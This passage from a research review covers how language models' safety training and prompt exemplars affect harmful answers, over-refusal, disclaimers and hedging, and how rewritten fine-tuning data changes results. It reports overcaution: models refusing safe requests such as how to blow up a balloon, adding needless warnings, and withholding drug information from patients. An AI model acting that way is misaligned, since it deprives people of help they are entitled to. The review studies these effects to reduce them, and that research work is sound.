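
wₜ = 2 / (1 + (P_new / P_old)^βₜ)

where P_old is the aligned model's original probability for the token, P_new is its current probability and βₜ sets the strength of the protection. At the start of training the two probabilities are equal and the weight is 1. Suppose training triples a token's probability. With β = 2, which the team used for tokens two to five, the weight falls to 0.2 and further change becomes slow. With β = 0.1, which they used after the fifth token, it is still about 0.95.

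This protection matters even when the new training data are harmless. After ordinary fine-tuning on summaries of conversations, Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. With the protection it was 3.2%, and the summaries were almost as good (50.1 against 51.7 on a measure of word overlap). The protection reduced performance more on grade-school maths, where Llama solved 37.4% of problems with it and 41.7% without it, but Gemma showed no such loss. Fine-tuning on restyled answers could carry a similar risk, since restyling changes the same first tokens.

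Recovery training becomes less effective further into an answer. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) gave a version of Gemma-2-9B with this training 500 tokens of harmful text to continue. It refused in 47–61% of cases, depending on the dataset, while the ordinary aligned version refused in at most 1.3%. Qi and colleagues trained on harmful beginnings of at most 100 tokens, so training on longer ones might help, but an answer could always run longer than those used in training.

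Any-Depth Alignment instead makes the model start its turn again. The software pauses the answer at intervals, such as every 100 tokens, and inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. The model then writes up to 20 tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software stops the answer. Otherwise, it discards them and the original answer continues. The method works because aligned models learned in training to refuse right after this marker. It restored refusal rates above 95% for most well-aligned models, but did worse with less aligned ones such as a DeepSeek model.

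A second version of the method uses a simple classifier to check the model's internal state at the inserted marker, instead of waiting for a written refusal. This stopped nearly 100% of harmful answers in all the open models, at depths of up to 2,500 tokens, and rarely flagged harmless ones. Even the DeepSeek model's internal states differed between harmful and harmless text, although its written output often didn't show the difference.

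The order of the training data can also matter. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, trained three models on pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same request. They ranked the pairs by whether the untrained model's own answer was closer to the safe or the unsafe one, then trained in three stages, from easy pairs to hard ones. Each stage limited how far the model could move from a reference model, and the newly trained model became the reference for the next stage.

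To see how deep the training reached, they measured how much it reduced the probability of each token yₜ in existing unsafe answers:

suppression at t = log P_before(yₜ) − log P_after(yₜ)

At positions 20 to 100, average suppression was 3.3 with standard training and 9.0 with staged training on the same data. If these are natural logarithms, standard training made a typical unsafe token about 27 times less likely, and staged training made it about 8,000 times less likely. On three safety tests, harmful responses fell from 23.5% with standard training to 9.9% with staged training, while refusals of harmless requests stayed at or near zero. Deeper suppression plausibly explains the improvement, but staged training also suppressed the first tokens more strongly, so depth may not be the only cause.

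### Exemplars that always open by agreeing

If every exemplar opens with "Absolutely", a base model may start its answer to a harmful request the same way. It would then have to refuse right after agreeing, which is rare in ordinary text. The safety scores of RIDE and URIAL prompts without a refusal exemplar suggest that this risk is greater for weaker base models, although the safety rules in the preamble may have prevented worse results.

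Applying the same friendly template to refusals seems to be a mistake. Hua and colleagues tested 20 exemplars that refused harmful requests, which raised the safety score by 1.93 points on average. GPT-4o then rewrote them in the combined style, following an exemplar that greets the user and agrees to help, and the rewritten versions raised the score by only 0.31. A separate style that refuses first and then offers useful information raised it by 2.19. Making the refusals longer also reduced the gain, to 0.11, so the opener may not be the main cause. The rewriting may have weakened or removed some of the refusals.

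URIAL's refusal exemplar avoids the problem by greeting the user and then declining. A greeting suits both refusals and helpful answers, so the exemplars can share a friendly tone without teaching the model to agree every time. This exemplar also shows a refusal that starts several words into an answer, although it doesn't show recovery from a harmful beginning. Anthropic is more direct in its prompt for Claude Opus 4.1, which tells Claude to say at the start which parts of a request it won't help with.

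In a cautious set of exemplars, every answer would therefore open with a greeting, only answers to harmless requests would open with agreement, and at least one answer would be a refusal. This would still give a base model less protection than an aligned model can have. Recovery training and staged training both change the weights, and Any-Depth Alignment depends on a marker that the model has learned to associate with refusing. A base model has not been trained to associate the heading before each answer in the URIAL prompt with refusing.

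## Closing disclaimers and whether they cause hedging

A disclaimer usually comes at the end of an answer, after the model has helped or refused. Two of URIAL's three exemplars end with a reminder about safety, law or ethics, and a base model might copy such reminders into answers that don't need them. But most of the evidence is about refusals, not disclaimers. Refusal exemplars make a base model much safer and only slightly worsen its other answers, while safety instructions in a prompt often make a model refuse harmless requests too.

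### Four forms of caution

Some forms of caution hinder the user more than others. The table shows four invented replies to the question "How do I sharpen a kitchen knife?"

| Form | Reply | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I'm sorry, but I can't help with sharpening blades." | The whole answer |
| Refusal that offers help | "I can't explain how to sharpen blades, but many kitchen shops will do it for you." | The method |
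| Disclaimer on a full answer | Complete instructions, then "Remember, knives are dangerous, so always be careful." | A little time |
| Hedge on a claim | "An angle of about 20 degrees may possibly work for some knives." | A clear fact |

Some qualifications are useful. For example, "Most Western knives need about 20 degrees, but many Japanese ones need about 15" helps the reader choose an angle, while the hedge in the table only makes the advice vaguer.

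The forms often occur together. One exemplar that Hua and colleagues tested for RIDE has a warning in the middle of a refusal that offers help. A user asks for eight insulting comments to destroy a classmate's reputation, and the assistant apologises, declines, warns that cyberbullying can do serious harm and suggests talking to a teacher or counsellor.

### What refusal exemplars do to other answers

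Adding the cyberbullying exemplar to an otherwise empty prompt raised the judge's safety score by 1.95 points. It also raised helpfulness by 0.47 and clarity by 0.76, even though the assistant in the exemplar refuses the user's request. The same pattern holds on average. The table gives the value impact of 20 refusals and 20 informative answers, all before restyling.

| Aspect | Informative answers | Refusals |
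|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| Factuality | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Depth | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Engagement | −0.56 | 0.03 |
| Clarity | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| Safety | 0.08 | 1.93 |

The refusals did better on every aspect than no exemplar, so an example of a refusal doesn't by itself make a base model unhelpful. But the baseline is weak, because a base model without any exemplar often fails to answer at all. The test questions also weren't designed to include harmless requests that sound dangerous, which a cautious model is most likely to refuse.

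Restyling changes how informative answers compare with refusals. Informative answers in the combined style raised helpfulness by 1.69, while refusals in their own best style raised it by 0.51. A refusal therefore takes a place in the prompt that a more useful example could fill. The next table shows the results when Hua and colleagues replaced one of three restyled informative answers with a refusal.

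| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.81 → 4.45 | 4.09 → 3.95 | 3.82 → 3.69 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.13 → 4.89 | 4.67 → 4.58 | 4.42 → 4.16 |
| OLMo-7B | 1.79 → 2.69 | 3.52 → 3.44 | 3.20 → 3.08 |

All three models became much safer and slightly less helpful. The drop in helpfulness may have nothing to do with caution, since the prompt also no longer included a long, detailed answer for the model to imitate.

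Most of the safety gain comes from the refusal itself, since even the dedicated refusal style added only 0.26 points. Of the unsuitable styles, the three-part structure reduced the average gain the most, to 0.04.

Safety similarly rose and helpfulness fell when Lin and colleagues expanded URIAL from three exemplars to eight. Llama-2-7B's safety score rose from 4.29 to 4.97, while its other five scores fell by between 0.02 points (clarity) and 0.20 points (depth). Caution probably doesn't explain most of this drop, because only one of the five added exemplars concerned safety. The others covered mathematics, coding, poetry and a procedure. Answers also became shorter, from an average of 200 words to 179, which could explain the loss of depth. With Mistral-7B, the larger prompt changed the scores less, and clarity and engagement rose slightly.

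### Safety prompts and over-refusal

*XSTEST* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for over-refusal with 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, such as "What's the best way to gut a fish?" It also includes 200 unsafe counterparts, written with as few changes as possible. For example, a question about how to kill a Python process becomes one about how to kill a person.

Human annotators sorted the answers into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal. In a partial refusal, the model both declines and helps, for example by calling killing time at the airport unsafe and then listing ways to pass the time there. An answer that offers only alternatives counts as a full refusal. The table shows how models responded to the safe questions.

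| Model | System prompt | Full refusals | Partial refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B-chat | Original | 38% | 21.6% |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | None | 14% | 15.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Guardrail prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | None | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4 | Standard | 6.4% | 2% |

The guardrail prompt clearly caused much of Mistral's over-refusal, since the model's weights were the same with and without it. With the prompt, Mistral refused to explain how to blow up a fake hospital for a film. The prompt also had a benefit, because without it the model complied with even the most unsafe requests.

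The Llama result is relevant to URIAL because URIAL's preamble comes from the Llama-2-chat system prompt. Meta stopped recommending that prompt after Röttger and colleagues, among others, criticized it, but URIAL's preamble kept the prompt's safety rules. A base model has no safety training for these rules to reinforce, so they may affect it less. Lin and colleagues write that URIAL keeps a flexible balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, but they support this with individual examples, such as the murder-mystery question that Llama-2-70B-chat refused. Running URIAL on XSTest with and without the safety rules would be a much better check.

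Some later models rarely refuse simple questions of this kind. Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, extended the test to 340 safe prompts. DeepSeek-R1 fully or partly refused 3.9% of them and Llama-3.3 refused 5.4%. Refusals were more common in conversations. The team wrote 30 scenarios, such as games and translation tasks, each with 20 requests that were safe in that setting. Of the four models tested, DeepSeek-R1 complied most often, at just over 60% on average.

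Models that refuse more aren't necessarily safer. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured how often 21 open-weight models refused harmless prompts and how often they produced harmful content in response to toxic ones. The two rates were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.03). Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.7% of harmless prompts but still produced harmful content for 11.7% of toxic ones. Qwen2.5-7B had rates of 0.80% and 0.16%. These comparisons are between models, however, and adding a safety prompt to a single model often increases refusals of both safe and unsafe requests.

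### Willingness to refuse and the ability to discriminate

When a prompt increases both kinds of refusal, the model may simply have become more willing to refuse. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates this willingness from the ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and F the share of safe requests that it refuses. Then

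d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A higher d′ means the model is better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones, and a lower c means it refuses more readily. For example, a model that refuses 84% of unsafe requests and 16% of safe ones has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. If c falls to −0.5 and d′ stays at 2, the model refuses 93% of unsafe requests but also 31% of safe ones.

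In *PSYCHOSAFE*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-27B a system prompt for supportive refusals. It set out a four-part template: a warm acknowledgement with a gentle refusal, a self-help step, sources of professional help and a short hopeful closing. They included example answers and an instruction to treat educational questions normally. They also fine-tuned a copy of the model on about 7,000 refusals in the same format. The table gives their XSTest results, with d′ and c calculated from the two refusal rates.

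| Version of Qwen3.5-27B | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 59.0% | 13.2% | 1.34 | 0.44 |
| Supportive-refusal prompt | 78.5% | 24.0% | 1.50 | −0.04 |
| Fine-tuned, no system prompt | 17.0% | 3.6% | 0.84 | 1.38 |

The prompt mostly made the model more willing to refuse. At its original d′ of 1.34, the model would have refused about 74% of unsafe requests if it had refused 24% of safe ones. Only 4 or 5 points of the 19.5-point safety gain therefore reflect better discrimination.

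Fine-tuning almost eliminated over-refusal on XSTest, but the model also stopped refusing most of the unsafe requests. On SORRY-Bench, the same model complied with none of the harmful requests, which span 44 categories. Barmina and colleagues attribute the poor XSTest result to narrow training data, which covered only five topics, including suicide, drugs and weapons. That can't be the whole explanation, because SORRY-Bench covers many other topics. The benchmarks also used different judges, which may have differed in how they classified supportive answers without a clear refusal.

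The fine-tuned model also overused its template. The team found that many of the answers with low relevance scores followed a generic crisis script, and some treated factual or harmless questions as emergencies, perhaps because all the training refusals came from only 14 hand-written answers. If every example answer ends with a reminder, a model could likewise add that reminder to answers where it doesn't belong.

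Many other models respond to safety prompts as Qwen did. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested 13 aligned models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with eight families of system prompts. One family told the model to answer directly where possible, another to refuse requests that could enable harm, and another to offer safe alternatives. The prompts in each family ranged from a vague priority to explicit rules with a default for uncertain cases.

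The choice of prompt family affected c much more than d′ (partial η² of 0.286 against 0.080, on a scale from 0 for no effect to 1 for the maximum). All 13 models refused more readily with the refusal prompts, where c averaged 0.302, than with the answering prompts, where it averaged 0.553. At the average d′ of about 2.37, these values correspond to refusing 81% of unsafe requests and 7% of safe ones with the refusal prompts, compared with 74% and 4% with the answering prompts.

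Between the vaguest and the most explicit prompts, the average threshold for refusing (c) fell from 0.506 to 0.363, but the models' ability to discriminate (d′) hardly changed, at 2.36 and 2.41. That ability depended mainly on the model. Adding detailed safety rules to a preamble should therefore produce more refusals, both warranted and unwarranted.

These estimates have some weaknesses. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested the three proprietary models on only 28 to 30 requests each. Their analysis of d′ and c counts an offer of safe alternatives as a non-refusal. Their automated labels matched a human rater's on only 68.6% of 105 answers, and most of the disagreements were about such offers. A base model that has only URIAL's preamble and exemplars to follow could also behave differently from an aligned one.

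### Changing the wording of the refusal

Changing the example answers can improve discrimination. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split refusals into a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and the reason for refusing. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples. In each version of the safety examples, they moved or removed one of these parts and kept the remaining wording as similar as possible. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

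| Content of the training refusals | Safe XSTest questions answered | Harmful AdvBench requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Statement, then reason | 39% | 2% |
| Statement in the middle of the reason | 58% | 3% |
| Reason, then statement | 60% | 2% |
| Statement only | 48% | 3% |
| Reason only | 71% | 2% |

The model trained on answers that opened with the statement refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, because it might cause harm. The model trained on reasons alone gave the steps. When asked how to blow up a house, that model gave no instructions and explained that doing so is illegal and dangerous. The statement's position plausibly matters because the first few words of an answer largely determine whether it is a refusal.

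Removing the statement raised d′ from about 1.8 to 2.6, according to the signal-detection formulas. On a second set of harmful requests, the rate of harmful answers rose from 2% to 6%, but d′ calculated with that set would still be 2.1. The models also remained about as resistant to jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving harmful answers. So the model became better at telling harmful requests from safe ones, as well as less inclined to refuse. Mistral-7B improved in much the same way, answering 75% of the safe questions instead of 49%.

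The reasons worked better when they were specific. Llama-3.1-8B answered 80% of safe questions after training on reasons that named the requested action, such as counterfeiting money, but 66% when the reasons referred only to "this kind of behavior". A specific reason depends on what the user wants to do, whereas a stock phrase can follow any request that contains an alarming word, so it may teach the model to react to that word.

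A reason such as "It is highly illegal and dangerous" reads much like a disclaimer. In this experiment, cautionary text caused less over-refusal than the standard apology. The judge counted partial refusals and overly cautious replies as failures to comply, so the improvement probably includes some reduction in hedging. But a disclaimer could have a different effect from these reasons, because it follows an answer instead of replacing one.

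Kim and Kim report that answers without the stock statement also reduce over-refusal when used as exemplars in a prompt. Leaving it out may still be risky with weaker base models. In *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, adding "However, I cannot assist with that request" to one exemplar made two Llama-2 models noticeably safer. That study didn't measure over-refusal, which the sentence may also have increased. Exemplar writers could keep the explicit refusal and put a specific reason before it.

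### Testing the disclaimer alone

None of these experiments changes only the closing disclaimer of an exemplar. In the most relevant URIAL test, Lin and colleagues gave Llama-2-70B either the energy exemplar alone or all three exemplars. Only the two added exemplars end with warnings, yet every score rose when they were included. Helpfulness went from 4.60 to 4.72, factuality from 4.54 to 4.65 and depth from 4.09 to 4.30. Any harm from the warnings was evidently smaller than the benefit of two more examples. The warnings may still have made the model add needless cautions that the judge didn't penalize.

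RIDE's exemplar about website cookies suggests the opposite. In it, the assistant responds to a harmless request by first saying what it can't do. The exemplar raised the safety score by 0.59 points but helpfulness by only 0.06. An initial statement of limits may therefore make a base model more cautious in general. But this is only one exemplar, so its subject or wording could equally be responsible.

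To test directly whether the disclaimer causes hedging, researchers could delete only the legal and ethical reminder from the detective exemplar. They could then ask the base model routine questions, such as how to bake bread, and questions with a real danger, such as which cleaning products not to mix. They would record whether each answer was complete, whether it contained a warning and whether it needed one. Counting the word "Remember" wouldn't be enough, since Llama-2-7B also used it for encouragement in its Bloody Mary advice.

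The XSTest categories would be too coarse to detect pointless warnings, because a complete answer with such a warning still counts as full compliance. Measuring hedging would require separate questions with known answers. Useful hedges should appear more often when the model is wrong than when it is right. If the disclaimer made hedges more common in both right and wrong answers, it would make answers vaguer without helping the reader see which ones to doubt.

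### Whether disclaimers help readers

Developers' own models now give medical disclaimers much less often. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked models released from 2022 onwards 500 medical questions based on common patient searches. The share of answers explicitly stating that the model isn't a medical professional or can't replace one fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 0.97% for 2025 models.

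The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and models from the same year could differ widely. Among the 2024 models, Gemini 1.5 Flash included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2.5%. How often disclaimers appeared also didn't match the danger very closely. GPT-3.5 Turbo added them to 80.7% of answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions.

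A later audit found much more caution, partly because it counted advice to consult a professional, which Sharma and colleagues had deliberately excluded. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) collected 35,055 answers to mental-health questions from 41 models. An automated judge found a disclaimer about being an AI or not a doctor in 11% of the answers, and advice to consult a professional in 85%. The 85% figure is approximate, since human coders agreed on this label only 77% of the time.

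The rise from 0.97% to 11% doesn't mean disclaimers are coming back, because the later audit covered only mental health, a subject that had attracted many disclaimers before, and a few models account for much of its total. Qwen 3.5 Plus included a disclaimer in 91% of its answers, while 21 of the 41 models did so in fewer than 2%.

The models were more cautious with the public than with clinicians. They recommended a professional in 95% of answers to patients and caregivers, compared with 66% of answers to clinicians describing the same cases. They also left out information they gave clinicians. When the question about binge-eating disorder was open-ended, 92% of answers to clinicians recommended lisdexamfetamine, the only drug approved for it in the United States, compared with 18% of answers to patients. The figure for patients was 79% when they asked specifically about medication. Counting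 disclaimers would miss these omissions. Some of the caution may be reasonable, because the clinicians' messages always named the diagnosis, while the patients' often only described symptoms.

Many of the warnings in these answers were specific. Of 541 answers that mentioned a benzodiazepine for generalised anxiety, 539 warned about dependence, set a time limit or said it wasn't a first choice. A patient can act on such warnings, whereas a statement that the model isn't a doctor doesn't show which part of the answer might be wrong.

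There is little evidence on how readers respond to general disclaimers. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) reports a small exploratory survey in which 52 people were shown short paragraphs about medicine, finance and AI. The paragraphs had either no disclaimer or one in small type at the end, in bold at the end or in a banner at the top. Average trust in the paragraphs was high, at 3.94 out of 5, and the disclaimer's position had no significant effect on how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them.

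That measure is not very reliable, because people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, close to the 3.40 from people who saw the bold version. Some participants commented that a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits, which increased their confidence in it. If that reaction is common, a routine disclaimer could have the opposite of its intended effect.

Sharma and colleagues still make a reasonable case for medical disclaimers. Fluent answers can sound like a clinician's advice, and a reader who trusts a wrong one may delay treatment. In their tests on medical images, the more accurate models gave fewer disclaimers (r = −0.64). But even accurate models make some mistakes, and readers may be less prepared for them. They recommend a disclaimer on every medical answer, adapted to how serious the case is.

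URIAL's fixed exemplars can't adapt in this way, because the same three answers come before every question. They can only show the model when a warning is appropriate, for instance by including a specific warning in an answer about a real danger and none in an answer about something harmless. URIAL partly does this already, since its energy answer ends without a warning. No one has tested whether a base model learns the distinction from so few examples.

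## Rewriting the answers in fine-tuning data

URIAL's exemplars are fixed, but each of the thousands of answers in a fine-tuning dataset can take a form that suits its question. Several teams have had a language model rewrite such answers and then fine-tuned on the results. The fine-tuned models usually score better with LLM judges, and sometimes also on tests with checkable answers. The new answers may help because they are better laid out, more like each other, or closer to what the base model would already write.

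### ReAlign: a format for each kind of task

*Reformatted Alignment* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called ReAlign. The team sorted requests into 46 tasks, such as writing an email, checking a fact or solving a maths puzzle, and wrote a format for each by hand. The format for a maths puzzle is a brief analysis, a list of steps, a second list explaining them, and then the result and a conclusion.

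A classifier assigns each question to a task. For five tasks that depend on facts, the software also searches Google and keeps the top five snippets. GPT-3.5 then rewrites the existing answer to match the task's format, using any snippets as evidence. It leaves the answer alone if the format would conflict with the user's request. The team exempted some tasks, including writing poems and stories. Only 16–30% of the answers in three general datasets changed substantially. In two mathematics datasets, GSM8K (grade-school problems) and MATH (competition problems), GPT-3.5 rewrote every answer.

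The gains were small with the general datasets. On a combined score from several LLM judges, roughly out of 10, LLaMA-2-13B gained 0.06 to 0.27 points and Mistral-7B gained 0.08 to 0.23. The gains were much larger in mathematics. The next table gives accuracy on GSM8K test problems.

| Model | Training problems | Original answers | Rewritten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B | GSM8K | 46.77% | 56.63% |
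| LLaMA-2-13B | MATH | 14.48% | 25.17% |
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 57.62% | 62.47% |
| Mistral-7B | MATH | 28.35% | 38.21% |

A program scored each response by comparing its last number with the correct answer, so a judge's preference for a style can't explain these gains. The scoring may still favour the new format, which always ends with the result. A model trained on the original MATH solutions might reach the right number but then write another one after it, and would be marked wrong. On the harder MATH test problems, the gains were only one or two percentage points.

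### Format, retrieved facts and length

Fan and colleagues rewrote one dataset, Open-Platypus, without the search results and trained LLaMA-2-13B on it to separate the effect of the new format from that of the retrieved facts.

| Training answers | Combined judge score | Knowledge tests | Factuality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.18 | 39.65 | 5.1 |
| New format only | 6.18 | 40.6 | 5.3 |
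| New format and retrieved facts | 6.24 | 41.35 | 5.5 |

The format alone produced about half the gains in knowledge and factuality, but none of the gain in the combined score. All these differences are small, though, and GPT-3.5 may have added its own facts even without the search results.

In a second test, the team separated the effects of format and length by having GPT-3.5 add step-by-step explanations to the GSM8K answers without imposing the format. The explained answers averaged 342 tokens, compared with 328 for the ReAlign versions and 131 for the originals. LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy rose from 46.77% to only 48.60% with the explanations, compared with 56.63% with the full format. Mistral-7B's fell from 61.25% to 53.37%, while the full format raised it to 68.16%. So longer answers alone didn't bring the improvement. On MATH, however, adding explanations worked about as well as the full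 format for LLaMA-2-13B.

The Mistral figures in this test are several points higher than those in the main results, although the model and data are the same. ReAlign scored 68.16% in this test and 62.47% in the main results. That 5.69-point gap is larger than ReAlign's gain in the main results, so only large differences between formats are convincing.

### Criticising an answer before rewriting it

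In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite the 1,000 longest answers in Alpaca, a dataset of 52,000 examples written by an earlier OpenAI model. GPT-3.5 first explained why each answer wasn't good, considering its helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, detail and structure. It then wrote a better answer "while preserving the same content". The researchers suggested that it adjust the level of detail or add bullet points.

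The team fine-tuned three base models on the refined answers and compared them with the same models fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples. On average, GPT-4 preferred the model trained on refined answers in 59.9% of cases and the LIMA model in 20.2%. The datasets differ in their questions as well as their answers, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of refinement. The effect of refining the same 1,000 examples is more informative. The win rates below are from AlpacaEval, without length control.

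| Base model | Before refinement | After refinement | Change in length of the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3.16% | 6.00% | −4% |
| Llama-2-13B | 4.80% | 8.44% | +49% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.13% | 11.74% | +25% |

Llama-2-7B's win rate almost doubled even though its answers became slightly shorter. Longer answers may account for part of the other two models' gains. The results on MT-Bench were weaker. Refinement raised Mistral-7B's score from 5.80 to 6.00, still below the 6.18 it got with LIMA.

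Refinement also improved scores on multiple-choice tests of reasoning and knowledge, which don't depend on a judge's preferences. Llama-2-7B averaged 53.1% before fine-tuning, about one point more after fine-tuning on the unrefined answers, and 56.4% after fine-tuning on the refined ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that detailed answers teach a model to work through a task properly. GPT-3.5 may also have corrected mistakes or added useful information, since it was prompted to consider accuracy.

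### Turning web pages into answers

A model that rewrites a web page into an answer can use facts it may not have learned. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation*, took documents from a web corpus and had one model write a question for each document to answer. A second model scored how well each question matched its document, and they kept the pairs with the top score. Llama-2-70B-chat then rewrote each remaining document as an assistant's answer, with instructions to copy text where possible and try not to add facts.

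Llama-2-70B beat an older OpenAI model in 87.42% of AlpacaEval comparisons when trained on the filtered but unrewritten pairs, and in 91.74% when the pairs were also rewritten. Rewriting without the filter gave 90.52%, so rewriting did more than filtering. In another test, Llama-2-70B-chat answered the questions without seeing the documents. Training on 25,600 of these answers gave a win rate of 87.58%, compared with 90.22% for the same number of rewritten documents.

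Both advantages nearly disappeared in the newer version of AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the opponent. The length-controlled win rate was 16.71% for filtered documents and 16.68% for filtered and rewritten ones. The rates without length control were also close, at 11.90% and 12.07%, so length control doesn't explain the change. When Claude 3 Opus judged the same comparison with length control, rewriting still led by 1.4 points. The benefit evidently depends on the opponent and the judge.

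One published example, a question about the Chicago Symphony Orchestra's first tour of Russia and Eastern Europe, shows why a source document can help. The source web page dates the tour to 1990 and names two recordings, and the rewritten answer repeats those facts. Without the page, Llama-2-70B-chat gave 1971 and listed different recordings. But the rewriter also kept an irrelevant paragraph congratulating a former conductor.

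In another example, the rewriter added content as well as style. It turned a single sentence announcing that Apple had completed its purchase of the music app Shazam into a press release of several paragraphs, with quotations from both companies' chief executives that weren't in the source. A model trained on answers like this could learn to invent quotations.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried two weaker rewriters, the much smaller Llama-2-7B-chat and a version of Llama-2-70B fine-tuned on only 3,200 conversations. Both produced worse training data, judging by the win rate of a 7B model trained on it. The second rewriter had the same pre-training as Llama-2-70B-chat, so pre-trained knowledge can't explain its worse results. A good rewriter apparently also needs to be able to organise and phrase an answer, an ability that comes partly from alignment training.

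### Selecting answers that share a style

Li, Hua and colleagues (2024), in *SCAR*, asked which parts of style matter for fine-tuning, and named two. Linguistic form covers the choice of function words, tone, sentence structure, punctuation and layout. Instructional surprisal is how unexpected the content is, given the question. When asked about sorting algorithms, for example, GPT-3.5 predictably suggests merge sort or quicksort, while a person might suggest something obscure. If y is an answer of T tokens to question x, a language model's surprisal is

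s(y | x) = −(1/T) · Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

A lower value means that the model finds the answer more predictable.

To vary form and content separately, the team compared three kinds of answer to the same questions. People wrote the first kind. A chat model reworded those answers to produce the second, changing their form but keeping their content. The chat model wrote the third kind from scratch, so both form and content were its own. The team trained Llama-3-8B on general questions from LIMA and CodeLlama-7B on programming questions.

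| Training answers | Llama-3-8B, length-controlled win rate | CodeLlama-7B, programs correct on first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.93% | 26.56% |
| Human, reworded by GPT-3.5 | 3.64% | 29.82% |
| Human, reworded by Llama-2-13B-chat | 3.77% | 26.61% |
| GPT-3.5's own | 5.67% | 31.00% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat's own | 6.22% | 26.42% |

Rewording by GPT-3.5 helped with both kinds of question, although GPT-4 rated the reworded answers no more correct than the originals. The chat models' own answers helped even more in most cases. Li and colleagues attribute this to consistency, because the chat models' answers varied less in form than people's, and the models' own answers also varied less in surprisal.

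Llama-2-13B-chat, a fairly weak model, improved the general answers about as much as GPT-3.5 did, which suggests that a rewriter doesn't have to add knowledge. On programming questions its rewording brought no benefit, probably because it introduced errors. GPT-4 rated correctness at 3.70 on average before the rewording and 2.68 after it.

SCAR itself is a ranker that picks out suitable answers from an existing dataset. The team trained it on all three kinds of answer to each question. It learned to score the chat model's own answer above the reworded one, and the reworded one above the human one, by minimising

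loss = Σ max(0, α − R(x, a) + R(x, b))

where R is the ranker's score, a is the answer that should rank higher, b is the other answer and α is the required margin. If a's score is 2.0, b's is 1.5 and α is 1, the pair adds 0.5 to the loss. Once a leads by at least 1, the pair adds nothing. Pairs counted only if both answers passed a quality threshold, so that the ranker wouldn't learn to reward well-styled mistakes.

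The ranker then scores every answer in a new dataset, and developers train on the highest-scoring ones. OLMo-7B had a win rate of 3.86% when trained on the full dataset of 320,000 examples, 5.37% with the best 10,000, 5.64% with the best 5,000, and 4.08% with the best 2,500, which is under 1% of the data. The programming model StarCoder-15.5B scored 40.14 when trained on 2,500 of 13,000 examples, compared with 37.85 on all of them. The full-data models were published versions trained by other developers, so differences in training may have contributed to these gains. When a single model had written all the answers, SCAR beat other selection methods by only about one to three points.

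### Format, consistency and fit

SCAR scores one answer at a time and doesn't measure how much the selected answers vary. In practice, it gives high scores to answers that resemble a chat model's. These tend to be consistent, but they also have clear layouts and may be easier for a base model to predict. However, the three explanations (consistency, layout and predictability) imply different results.

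| Explanation | What should help | What shouldn't matter |
|---|---|---|
| Better format | A clearer layout in any answer, even if the others stay the same | Which model learns from the answers |
| Greater consistency | Less variation between answers | Whether the shared style is polished or plain |
| Closer fit | Answers that the model in training already finds probable | Whether readers find the layout attractive |

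Answers fit better when their average surprisal under the model being trained is lower, and they are more consistent when their surprisal varies less. Three answers with surprisals of 1.0, 1.0 and 1.0 are perfectly consistent, while three with 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 are less consistent but fit better.

One ReAlign experiment is hard to explain by consistency. Fan and colleagues mixed rewritten Alpaca answers with originals in different proportions. Rewriting 5% of the dataset gave LLaMA-2-13B 67% of the improvement in the judges' combined score that it got from the full version, in which about 30% was rewritten. Reformatting a small minority of answers should make a dataset less consistent, yet it helped. The total improvement was only 0.27 points, so the 67% estimate is rough. The GSM8K test with explanations also supports format as the explanation, because GPT-3.5 had processed the answers in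 both versions and only the formatted ones brought a large gain.

The most direct evidence on fit comes from *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (Zhang, Dai and Peng, 2025). Its method, GRAPE, collects several answers to each question and keeps the one to which the model being trained assigns the highest probability, without rewriting it. In the first experiment, the candidates were all step-by-step solutions to maths, logic and programming problems whose final answers were checked, so the format was roughly constant.

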